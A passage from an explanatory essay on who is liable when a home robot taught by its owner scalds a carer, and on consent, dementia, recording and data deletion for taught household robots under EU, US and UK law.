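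A manufacturer has little to gain from arguing that Ana's lesson substantially modified its robot, and the argument might even help Mara. If the change was within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can't escape liability by saying that the defect arose after sale. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial modification can restart that period. The European Parliament and Council expected that continuous learning could cause such a modification, in which case the new period starts when the change occurs.

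### The other possible defendants

| Defendant | When Mara might have a claim |
|---|---|
| Supplier of the learned model | The model was a defective component that made the robot defective |
| Importer | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Shop or online platform | Mainly if it can't name a responsible company in the EU within a month |
| Remote operator | The operator steered or taught the robot carelessly |
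| Care agency | It sent Mara to work beside a robot it knew to be dangerous, or retrained robots and supplied them to clients |
| Ana | She taught or supervised the robot carelessly |

The robot's manufacturer and the model's supplier can each be liable for the whole €20,000, so Mara doesn't have to work out which company's code failed. The supplier can avoid liability if the defect came from the robot's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. If the model is free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, only the company that built it into the robot is liable.

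It is less clear how the Directive applies to a remote operator. It treats a digital service as a component if the robot can't perform one of its functions without it, and an expert mode for new chores could qualify. But the Directive doesn't otherwise cover services, so a court might treat the operator's steering as ordinary human work. Mara would then have to prove that the operator was careless, and if she did, the operator's employer would usually be liable too.

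Mara's agency may be the least useful party to sue. In many countries, workplace accident insurance pays an injured employee without proof of fault, and in exchange she normally can't sue her employer. She can still sue the manufacturer, and the insurer may also try to recover its payments from the manufacturer.

### Was Ana negligent?

A claim against Ana depends on national law, but Mara would usually have to show that Ana failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the burn. The standard is what a sensible person would have done, not a robotics engineer. A sensible person might well know not to teach with a brimming mug, but might not know that three similar demonstrations can leave a robot unable to recognise a person in a doorway. If the robot announced after the third trip that it was ready, Ana had some reason to believe it.

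Ana's conduct after the lesson could matter more. If the robot bumped Mara on Monday and Ana let it carry hot tea again on Tuesday, she did so after a warning that anyone could understand.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims over harm caused by AI easier to prove. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did. For private users, the presumption would have applied mainly to those who had materially interfered with how the system operated. The parties could have disputed whether teaching a robot a new task counted as interference. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so an injured person has to rely on national rules of proof.

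Ana's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes Mara if the robot was also defective, because under the Directive a third party's conduct can't reduce the victim's compensation. The manufacturer can pay Mara and then try to recover part of the money from Ana, if national law allows it. But the victim's own carelessness can reduce the award. If Ana had scalded herself and a court found her 30% responsible, it could cut her compensation from €20,000 to €14,000. If the tea had scalded Luis, the manufacturer would owe him the full amount, because he isn't responsible for his wife's mistakes.

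### How could Mara prove a defect?

Mara has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. She can show the damage with her scar and hospital bill, but the manufacturer has the software and possibly the recordings. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds. The court can also require it to compile that evidence clearly in a new document.

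Courts must also presume some facts unless the manufacturer disproves them. They presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence it has to disclose
- the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use

A robot that throws tea across an empty room has obviously malfunctioned, but a collision with someone in a doorway may not be an obvious malfunction, because people collide in doorways too. Mara may therefore need a further rule, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause. The recitals give machine learning as an example of this complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. According to Reed Smith, the drafts in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language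 than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive.

### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law. In many states, Mara could show a *design defect* by identifying a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the burn at an acceptable cost. A temperature sensor that stops the robot from lifting open hot drinks is a good candidate. Some states use a different test, either instead or as well, which is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Mara may find this test easier to meet, since most people would expect a household robot to stop for a person.

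Mara could also claim *failure to warn*. The manufacturer may reply that the manual warned about hot drinks and that Ana ignored it. But Mara never saw the manual, and in many states a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the manufacturer could easily have improved.

Manufacturers usually have a defence when an injury results from misuse or later alteration that they couldn't reasonably have foreseen. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee users teaching the robot when the robot has a button for starting a lesson. The defence would be stronger if Ana had taped over a sensor to make the robot accept a boiling kettle.

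States differ most in how they divide the loss. Suppose a jury values the injury at $20,000 and finds the manufacturer 50% responsible, Ana 30%, and Mara 20% because she was looking at her phone.

| Rule | Most Mara can collect from the manufacturer | Most she can collect from Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Any defendant can be made to pay the others' shares | $16,000 in total from either | $16,000 in total from either |
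| Any fault by the victim bars a negligence claim | $0 | $0 |

Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, with exceptions, Washington, D.C. still deny any award to a victim who was partly at fault. Most other states reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault and deny it if that share reaches half or, in some states, exceeds half. California and New York reduce the award in proportion, however large the victim's share. If Ana has no savings or insurance, Mara will be left $6,000 short in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. Under the EU Directive, the manufacturer would bear the risk that Ana cannot pay.

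Existing robot lawsuits offer only partial guidance. According to The Robot Report, the husband of Wanda Holbrook, a technician killed by a factory robot, sued five companies that had designed, built or installed the machinery. All five responded that the negligence was Holbrook's. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a skull. Figure denied this. That case is about his dismissal, so it doesn't settle who is liable when a robot injures someone at home.

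### What should the robot record?

Lawyers don't always need to find the faulty part of a program to prove fault. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that courts can infer fault from the circumstances, as they have long done for accidents that wouldn't normally happen without negligence. Modern machines record enough data for their logs to support this inference. Logs can also be evidence against the user. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) considers a robot that injures someone while a company uses it to provide educational services. The victim could compare the logs with the instructions for use to show that the company hadn't taken proper care.

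An ordinary accident log would show that the robot was moving at 0.5 m/s and didn't brake. To find out whether the problem was Ana's teaching or the robot's learning, an investigator needs more:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Every demonstration, including discarded ones | Whether Ana ever paused at the doorway, and how full the mug was |
| The exact policy, base model and settings | What the robot had learned on the day |
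| Camera images, forces and commands from the last minute | Whether the robot detected Mara before the mug tipped |
| Commands before and after the safety filter | Whether the filter failed or never stepped in |
| Previews, questions, warnings and Ana's answers | What Ana could have known |
| Remote sessions and updates | Whether somebody else had changed the task |

The demonstrations alone may settle the question if they show Ana rushing through the doorway with a full mug. If they look reasonable, the investigator could train one fresh copy of the robot's original model on Ana's demonstrations and another on an expert's. She could then run 50 trips with each copy, using cold water and a padded dummy in place of Mara, and count the spills.

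| Condition | Ana's demonstrations | Expert's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Empty doorway | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Dummy in the doorway | 20 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

These invented results would suggest the robot is at fault, because it fails almost as often after the expert's teaching as after Ana's. If the expert's version had spilled only once with the dummy in the doorway, Ana's demonstrations would clearly have contributed. That still wouldn't make her negligent, because the expert may have known to put a person in the doorway during teaching and Ana may not have. A fairer comparison would add demonstrations from ten careful beginners given the same instructions as Ana. If the robot spills after their demonstrations too, the teaching system is unsafe for the people it was sold to.

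This test is impossible if the robot has overwritten the policy. A robot that keeps learning should therefore save a copy of the policy as soon as it detects a collision or a spill, and stop learning until someone has secured the data. Because the manufacturer is the most likely defendant, it should not have sole control of the copy.

The Directive gives manufacturers only a limited incentive to keep such records. A court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence or if the robot lacks a log that the law requires. But the log required by the Machinery Regulation doesn't cover demonstrations, and a company that never stored Ana's lessons has no record of them to withhold. Mara could still argue that the missing data makes proof excessively difficult, but a rule requiring companies to keep the data would help her more.

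### Who is insured?

Home insurance often covers injuries that a resident negligently causes to a visitor. It would help little if Ana had taught the robot carefully, because the insurer generally pays only when she is legally liable. Many policies also exclude injuries to household members, such as Luis, and to domestic employees, which could include Mara if Ana employs her directly. Ana should ask her insurer in writing whether the policy covers a robot she has taught herself, since probably few policies were written with that in mind.

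A manufacturer's insurance matters because a young robot company could go bankrupt before Mara wins her case. The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. It allows countries to set up schemes that compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent or nobody is liable, but doesn't require them to.

### Who should be responsible?

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so it may be unjust to blame anyone. Ana's robot fits this description well because the manufacturer has never seen her kitchen and she can't read the policy. On a Stanford website, the law professor Ryan Calo similarly argues that victims can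 treat a crashed driverless car as a defective product, but that courts will struggle when a robot causes a truly unexpected harm.

One reply is that the manufacturer can be held responsible without having predicted this particular spill, because it chose to sell the robot knowing that people would teach it to carry drinks, that some lessons would go wrong and that hot drinks burn. Another is that liability without fault allows compensation even when nobody is to blame. These replies are convincing for most accidents, but not all. If the robot was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect and Ana was careful, there is neither a defect nor negligence, and Mara may have to bear the loss herself.

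The opposite danger is that a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described such a person as a *moral crumple zone*. They absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Ana is an obvious candidate. The manufacturer could have her tap "I have checked this task" after each lesson and later present the tap as proof that the spill was her fault. The Directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to avoid its liability to Mara, but the tap could still help it recover money from Ana.

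The nearest person is sometimes to blame. If Ana saw the robot nearly scald someone and then switched off its speed limit because it was too slow, calling her a crumple zone would excuse too much. What she knew and whether she could have acted on it both matter.

Supporters of *strict liability for the manufacturer* argue that the manufacturer designed the teaching process, can spot patterns across thousands of homes and can include the cost of accidents in the robot's price. The European Parliament and Council call liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly. The main objection is that manufacturers might respond by tightly restricting the robots, which would harm the disabled people who need them most.

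Supporters of *shared fault* reply that teachers also need a reason to be careful. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, suggested that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the length of the training and the robot's capacity to learn. It also distinguished trained skills from those the robot acquires by itself. For home robots, length of training is a poor measure of responsibility. Someone who gives 30 varied demonstrations would bear more responsibility than someone who gives three sloppy ones, although the longer lesson is probably safer. The distinction between trained and self-acquired skills also breaks down when a robot fills the gaps in three demonstrations with what it learned from thousands of other recordings.

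*No-fault compensation* would pay Mara without a dispute about defects or demonstrations. The resolution raised the possibility of compulsory insurance backed by a fund, and New Zealand has had no-fault compensation for accidental injuries of all kinds since 1974. If one home robot in 1,000 caused a €20,000 injury each year, an annual levy of €20 per robot would cover the payments, before administrative costs. But every manufacturer would pay the same levy, however dangerous its robots were, which would weaken the incentive to make them safer. Charging more for models that injure more people would restore some of that incentive, but would require the same logs as a lawsuit.

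It would probably be best for Mara if she could collect first from the manufacturer or a fund, which could then recover the money from Ana only if Ana had been seriously careless. Mara could then pay her hospital bill without suing a 79-year-old client, and Ana would still have a reason not to ignore a near miss. The Directive already provides much of this when the robot is defective, but any later claim against Ana depends on national law, which may allow one even for a mistake that most beginners would have made.

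## Whose consent is needed?

A robot can wrong someone without injuring them, for example by holding a cup to Luis's lips when he doesn't want to drink. Ana bought the robot and taught it, so she has clearly agreed to what it does. Luis and Mara may not have agreed to anything. Living with a taught robot involves at least four separate agreements:

| Agreement | Who has to give it | What a refusal might look like |
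|---|---|---|
| To having the robot in the home | Everyone who lives there | Luis doesn't want it in the bedroom |
| To a taught behaviour | The person the robot touches or serves | Luis accepts tea on the table but not a cup at his mouth |
| To the recording of demonstrations | Everyone the camera or microphone picks up | Mara doesn't want anyone to film her at work |
| To reuse for training, or viewing by remote operators | The same people | Ana wants the recordings to stay in the home |

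Existing law deals mostly with the last two. Haklidir (2026) points out in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* that the consent rules in EU data protection law cover data processing, not physical actions. The EU's Machinery Regulation doesn't require a robot to check that people nearby have agreed to what it is doing.

### What makes consent valid?

Consent normally counts only if the person is informed, acts voluntarily, has the capacity to decide and can change their mind. All four conditions are harder to meet when the robot's behaviour can change after the person has agreed.

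Suppose Luis agrees in March that the robot may bring tea to his table, and in May Ana teaches it to lift the cup to his mouth. His earlier agreement doesn't cover this, because he wasn't informed about it. But he doesn't need to be asked again every time the robot puts the cup down five centimetres further left. A workable rule is to ask again when the robot will touch a new part of the body, handle something more dangerous or show its recordings to someone new. Software updates are harder to handle, because a retrained policy may do the old task in a new way that Ana can't describe to him.

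Consent is *voluntary* only if refusing is a real option. If Luis's alternative is to wait three hours for Mara, he may agree only because he is thirsty. Mara may be able to avoid the camera only by giving up a client. Companies also add pressure. 1X chief executive Bernt Børnich presents privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO works better the more data its owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Tau attributes the price of its cleaning service to recording, according to The Gadgeteer (2026). That may be fair to the customer who gets the discount, but Mara would give up the same privacy without saving any money.

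Consent must also be revocable. Luis needs a stop control that he can operate, and his refusals must have a lasting effect. If he pushes the cup away every day this week, the robot should take that into account next week.

### Dementia and changing capacity

In many legal systems, whether Luis has the capacity to consent depends on the particular decision and when he has to make it, so a diagnosis of dementia doesn't settle the question. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, others must presume that an adult can decide and must help him to do so before concluding that he can't. An unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity. He lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it or communicate his decision.

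Luis may therefore be able to decide whether he wants the robot to bring him tea, but not whether a company may keep video of him indefinitely. He may also be able to make a decision in the morning that he can't make by evening. If the decision can wait, Ana should ask him at the time of day when he is at his best. Getting the same answer from him on three mornings is much better evidence of what he wants than a single yes.

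The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In *supported decision-making*, Luis still decides, with help. Mara could let him hold the cup, show him the movement with an empty one and then ask whether he would prefer the robot, her or a straw. In 2014, the committee that monitors the Convention called on states to replace systems in which someone else decides in a person's supposed best interests. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences.

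Many countries still allow proxies, but marriage doesn't automatically make Ana one. In England, she would generally need a power of attorney or a court appointment to decide for Luis, although the law protects carers who act in his best interests when he lacks capacity. She also has a conflict of interest, because she taught the task and would like a rest from holding the cup. Someone who didn't teach the task and wouldn't get a rest from it should share the decision.

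Luis's own reaction still matters even if a proxy has agreed. Researchers use the word *assent* for the willingness of someone who can't give full legal consent. In *It’s like a pet... but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, for example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained written consent from adults and verbal assent from children before asking them about household robots. Luis can assent without words by reaching for the cup, and refuse by closing his mouth.

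### When Luis turns his head away

Ana has taught the robot to bring Luis's cup to his lips, but he turns his head away as it approaches. He may not be thirsty, the tea may be too hot, or a noise outside may have caught his attention. The robot should stop moving towards his mouth in every case, so it doesn't need to identify the reason.

A learned policy could easily do the opposite. If Luis drank every time Ana demonstrated the task, the demonstrations contain no refusals, and the policy could learn the simple rule "bring the rim to the mouth". Accurate tracking helps when he merely nods, but when he turns away to refuse, it would make the cup follow his mouth. The manufacturer should therefore build in the response to a refusal, so that no demonstration can change it.

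According to *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), most earlier feeding robots brought the food to a point outside the mouth, and the user moved forward to bite it. The user therefore consents to each bite by moving forward and can refuse by staying still. This would suit Luis, but it doesn't work for people who can't lean forward. The paper's own robot places food inside the mouth and detects the bite by sensing force.

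*WAFFLE* (2025) presents a robot that uses wearable sensors to decide whether to continue or stop. It sometimes stopped by mistake when a person opened their mouth to eat, so it now commits to finishing the movement once it is within 5 centimetres of the mouth. Two disabled people have used the system at home, and this rule makes sense for someone who has asked for the bite. But with a cup moving at 5 centimetres per second, Luis might not be able to stop it by turning away in the last second.

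A better response for Luis would be:

1. Stop, then put the cup on the table within his reach.
2. Offer it once more after a few minutes, from where he can see it coming.
3. If he refuses again, end the task and tell Ana or Mara.

The second offer is debatable. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked 23 people (five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders) about a robot that would remind nursing home residents of their therapy sessions and take them there. Everyone agreed that a resident's refusal should be final, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the person first, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Holding a cup near someone's face is more intrusive than encouraging them with words, so a robot should probably make no more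 than one further offer on its own.

Somebody needs to know about the refusal, because it could be a sign of pain or illness, and older people can become dehydrated quickly. If Luis refuses on several days, the household should suspend the task even if a proxy has approved it. Drinking doesn't prove that he agrees, because some people with dementia open their mouths from reflex or habit when something touches their lips.

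### Protection and the dignity of risk

In 1972, the American chaplain Robert Perske argued that people with intellectual disabilities should have the *dignity of risk*, meaning the chance to take the ordinary risks of life. Overprotection can deprive someone of dignity even when it is kindly meant. Similarly, the UN committee wrote in 2014 that protection from undue influence must respect a person's right to "take risks and make mistakes".

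This challenges some of the safest advice about the tea task. Lukewarm tea in a lidded cup prevents most burns, but Luis may dislike it and find the lid childish. If he understands that the robot may spill, a flat ban on hot tea in an open cup takes away a choice that other men his age have without passing a test.

Henry Evans's priorities show what a disabled person may consider worth some risk and effort. Olatunji and colleagues report that he chose feeding himself as one of his five main tasks, although muscle spasms made it tiring. He also used the robot to play poker with friends and to tow a laundry basket so that he could share the housework with his wife again. A carer could have done all of this for him if safety had been the only consideration.

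Some residents told Zhong and Schmiedel that they wanted to return from therapy without the robot, but one carer said that some residents can't judge the danger, so safety must come first. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend looking for a design that keeps the resident both safe and independent before giving up either. They also cite earlier focus groups in which older people and carers ranked autonomy above other values, except when safety was at risk.

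Melvyn Freeman and colleagues objected more broadly in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the UN committee's position could undermine disabled people's other rights, including the right to health, by ruling out decisions on their behalf even when they can't decide for themselves. This objection is strong on an evening when Luis can't remember that the tea is hot, but much weaker on a morning when he can explain the risk and still wants the open cup.

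The dignity of risk has two clearer limits. First, it covers only risks to oneself, so Luis can accept a spill on his own lap but not on Mara's arm. Second, a person can accept only a risk that somebody has explained. The household's own trials can't show how rare spills are, so a manufacturer that hasn't tested its robot can't excuse a spill by saying that Luis accepted the risk.

### What people want from a robot at home

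Potter, Hawley and colleagues (2026), in *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging*, held two rounds of workshops in three places in the UK. The first round had 20 older people and 10 relatives, friends or carers, and the second had 17 and 9. The older participants were aged 55 to 96. In the second round, they discussed drawings of imaginary robots, including one that helped people use the toilet.

Participants' main concern was safety, which for them included surveillance and unauthorised access to their data. They also wanted robots that could explain their actions. Some of their wishes conflict. Several participants were anxious about everyday situations such as answering the door, and one suggestion was a device that would identify whoever was knocking. This might make a resident feel safer, but it would probably have to record every caller.

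Li and colleagues had 36 people from 15 American households design privacy features for a mobile robot in a laboratory furnished like a living room. Every household wanted to control when the robot collected data and what it kept. Most participants didn't want data shared with the manufacturer without their explicit permission, and many preferred storage that the manufacturer couldn't access. About half the households wanted to restrict how guests could interact with the robot.

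Controlling what the robot collects also takes work. One participant said that having to tell it repeatedly not to collect something would be "a little too much". The participants' average age was 32, so the study shows little about what a couple like Ana and Luis could manage.

People may also accept a loss of privacy in return for less housework. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a WhatsApp poll about a robot that learns from data collected in the home. Of the 870 people who answered, 409 had doubts but still thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy, and 48 were happy with the training. Readers chose whether to answer, so the results don't represent the public.

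### Cameras and remote operators

Tau's terms are unusually explicit. Its cleaning robot has cameras on its head and both wrists, and recording is compulsory. KTVU reports that a remote operator watches live, and that supervisors, support staff, engineers and contractors can also access the footage. Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion, and trains its models on unblurred faces. According to The Gadgeteer, Tau's licence to use the footage continues after the customer closes their account.

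Tau doesn't use facial recognition or sell the data. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and the customer can exclude other areas. The microphones are off, so the operator can talk to the household but can't hear it. This protects private conversations, but if Luis said "stop", the operator wouldn't hear him through the robot.

NEO's published documents are less informative. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the person placing the order, who confirms that they have read and consented to the privacy policy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) deals mainly with the company's website and doesn't mention the robot's cameras or remote operators. Buyers will have to accept separate terms of sale, which may fill this gap.

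1X requires early buyers to agree that its staff can see into the home, but says owners will be able to choose when operators may connect, set no-go zones and have people's faces blurred. Blurring is a problem in personal care, because the operator can't see Luis turn his face away. TechRadar also describes a way to opt out of data sharing, which is separate from choosing whether to let an operator help with a chore.

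Some operators see much less. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* explains that Weave's staff take over its laundry robot for 5 to 10 seconds to correct a mistake, using the head and wrist cameras. Even a connection this short can surprise a visitor, since people near a robot may not know whether a remote operator or the software is controlling it, as IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* warns. NEO's ears light up when a person takes control, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, but a visiting neighbour won't know what the light means.

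### Where the household exemption ends

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover what a person does as part of a "purely personal or household activity". If the robot stores Ana's demonstrations on its own computer and no company can see them, she probably doesn't need a legal basis under the GDPR to film Luis or the neighbour. She should still tell them, as a matter of courtesy and trust.

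The exemption is for individuals acting privately, and it can stop applying in several ways:

- The manufacturer trains a model on the recordings or lets its operators watch. The company must then comply with the GDPR, even if Ana doesn't have to.
- A care agency has Mara record demonstrations as part of her job.
- The robot films a public space. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a security camera on a family home fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the street. A robot that takes the rubbish through a shared hallway might raise the same problem.
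- Ana posts a demonstration online for anyone to see.

Once the GDPR applies, the company needs a legal basis for using recordings of each identifiable person. Ana can't consent for the neighbour by ticking a box in an app. The company may be able to rely on its *legitimate interests* instead, if the neighbour's interests don't outweigh them. A video of a robot feeding Luis is more sensitive because it reveals something about his health, and using it normally requires his explicit consent or another specific ground.

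Consent under the GDPR must also be freely given. That is doubtful if a company refuses to clean a kitchen unless the customer agrees to model training that the cleaning doesn't require. Tau's compulsory recording would therefore be harder to justify in Europe than in San Francisco, the only city Tau serves.

### Can anyone delete a taught skill?

Manufacturers can share what one robot learns with the rest of its *fleet*, all the connected robots that use the same software. Whether Ana can later withdraw her lesson depends on how the robot learned it.

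| What the lesson became | How to delete it | What sharing changes |
|---|---|---|
| A recording to replay, or a video prompt | Delete the file | Every copy has to go |
| A movement primitive or a separate policy | Delete its weights and the recordings behind them | Every copy has to go |
| Training data for a shared model | Delete the recordings and retrain the model without them | Every robot needs the new model |

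Deleting copies of a skill is manageable. If a company recalls a skill from 10,000 robots and 2% are offline, 200 keep it until they reconnect. Removing Ana's demonstrations from a shared model is much harder, because their effect is spread across weights that also encode thousands of other lessons. KTVU reports that Tau tells customers it will stop using deleted footage but can't "un-train" a model. Researchers are developing *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining, but it is difficult to verify that nothing remains.

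Regulators can order a company to delete an entire model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' photos. European data protection authorities stated in 2024 that they may order the deletion of a model if its developer processed personal data unlawfully. But if Luis validly consented and later withdraws his consent, the earlier training remains lawful under the GDPR. His withdrawal may keep his data out of the next model without changing the current one.

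Deletion can also harm others. If Mara has been scalded, the demonstrations may be her best evidence, and the GDPR allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims. If 500 households rely on a skill that includes Ana's lesson, suddenly withdrawing it could leave some without help at breakfast. A manufacturer can avoid much of this by keeping each household's lessons separate and adding them to a shared model only if everyone recorded in them has agreed.

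### Designs for asking and withdrawing

Haklidir proposes that robots store consent as a record that software can check before each action:

C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

The consent record lists the person who consented (H), the permitted actions (A), the places or parts of the body they apply to (S), the period (T), the exclusions (E), and whether the permission can pass to another robot (P). Luis's record might allow the robot to bring a mug to his side table until the end of the month but exclude any contact with his face. If Ana then teaches the robot to lift the mug to his lips, the new task conflicts with the record, and the robot has to ask.

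The proposal includes a measure of *scope creep*, the share of the robot's current tasks that the original consent did not cover. If the robot does five tasks for Luis and he agreed to two of them, its scope creep is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Haklidir designed the measure for robots that pass tasks to one another, but it works equally well for a household that keeps teaching its robot new tasks.

Another score, Γ, estimates when an old consent is no longer good enough:

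Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A(S)

The four terms measure how irreversible the action is, how long ago the person consented, how many times robots have passed the task on and how vague the permission was. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. In an invented hospital example, giving medicine scores 0.495, above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks for consent again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead. Nobody has yet calibrated the weights, and actions need to be classified carefully. Haklidir lists moving a cup as reversible, but a robot that spills hot tea on Luis while moving a cup can't undo the harm.

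This scheme always requires fresh consent for physical contact with a vulnerable person, whatever the score. If the robot asked before every sip, four cups a day at 20 sips each would mean 80 questions. It would be better to ask once at the start of each drink and treat any sign of refusal as a no. Nobody can tell from the record whether Luis understood the question.

Other designs deal with refusal, touch and recording, and some of them have had more testing:

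| Design | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Fresh consent before contact | Proposed, with worked scenarios but no trial |
| Sensors that tell a feeding robot to continue or stop | Two disabled people used it at home |
| Gestures that users define themselves | A feeding robot called FEAST offers them and has operated in homes |
| Guest mode, camera covers and recording signals | Households suggested them, but nobody has tested them in those homes |

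*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST and a speech interface for a feeding robot that 11 older adults tried. Custom gestures could help Luis, because the people who know him could register the small movements he makes when he has had enough. *Mirror Skin* (2025) presents a robot surface that shows where the robot is about to touch someone, and notes a gap in research on signalling touch. Such a warning gives a person time to refuse, but Luis may not understand a picture on a robot's arm, so Mara could say "here comes your tea" and watch his face.

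A visible *teaching mode* would help everyone else in the room. The robot would record demonstrations only while a light was on and after a spoken announcement, and a physical cover would block the camera at other times. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues suggested similar signals and covers. Some also wanted a guest mode that started when the robot failed to recognise a face or voice, but the robot would then have to analyse a visitor's face or voice without their consent. A switch by the front door would avoid that, but Ana would have to remember to use it.

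Withdrawing consent should take no more effort than giving it. Ana may be able to use an app, but Luis needs something he can do from his chair, such as pushing the cup away. The robot should then suspend that task and keep doing the ones he still accepts, because he may put up with a cup at his lips if refusing it means the robot will also stop putting tea on his table.
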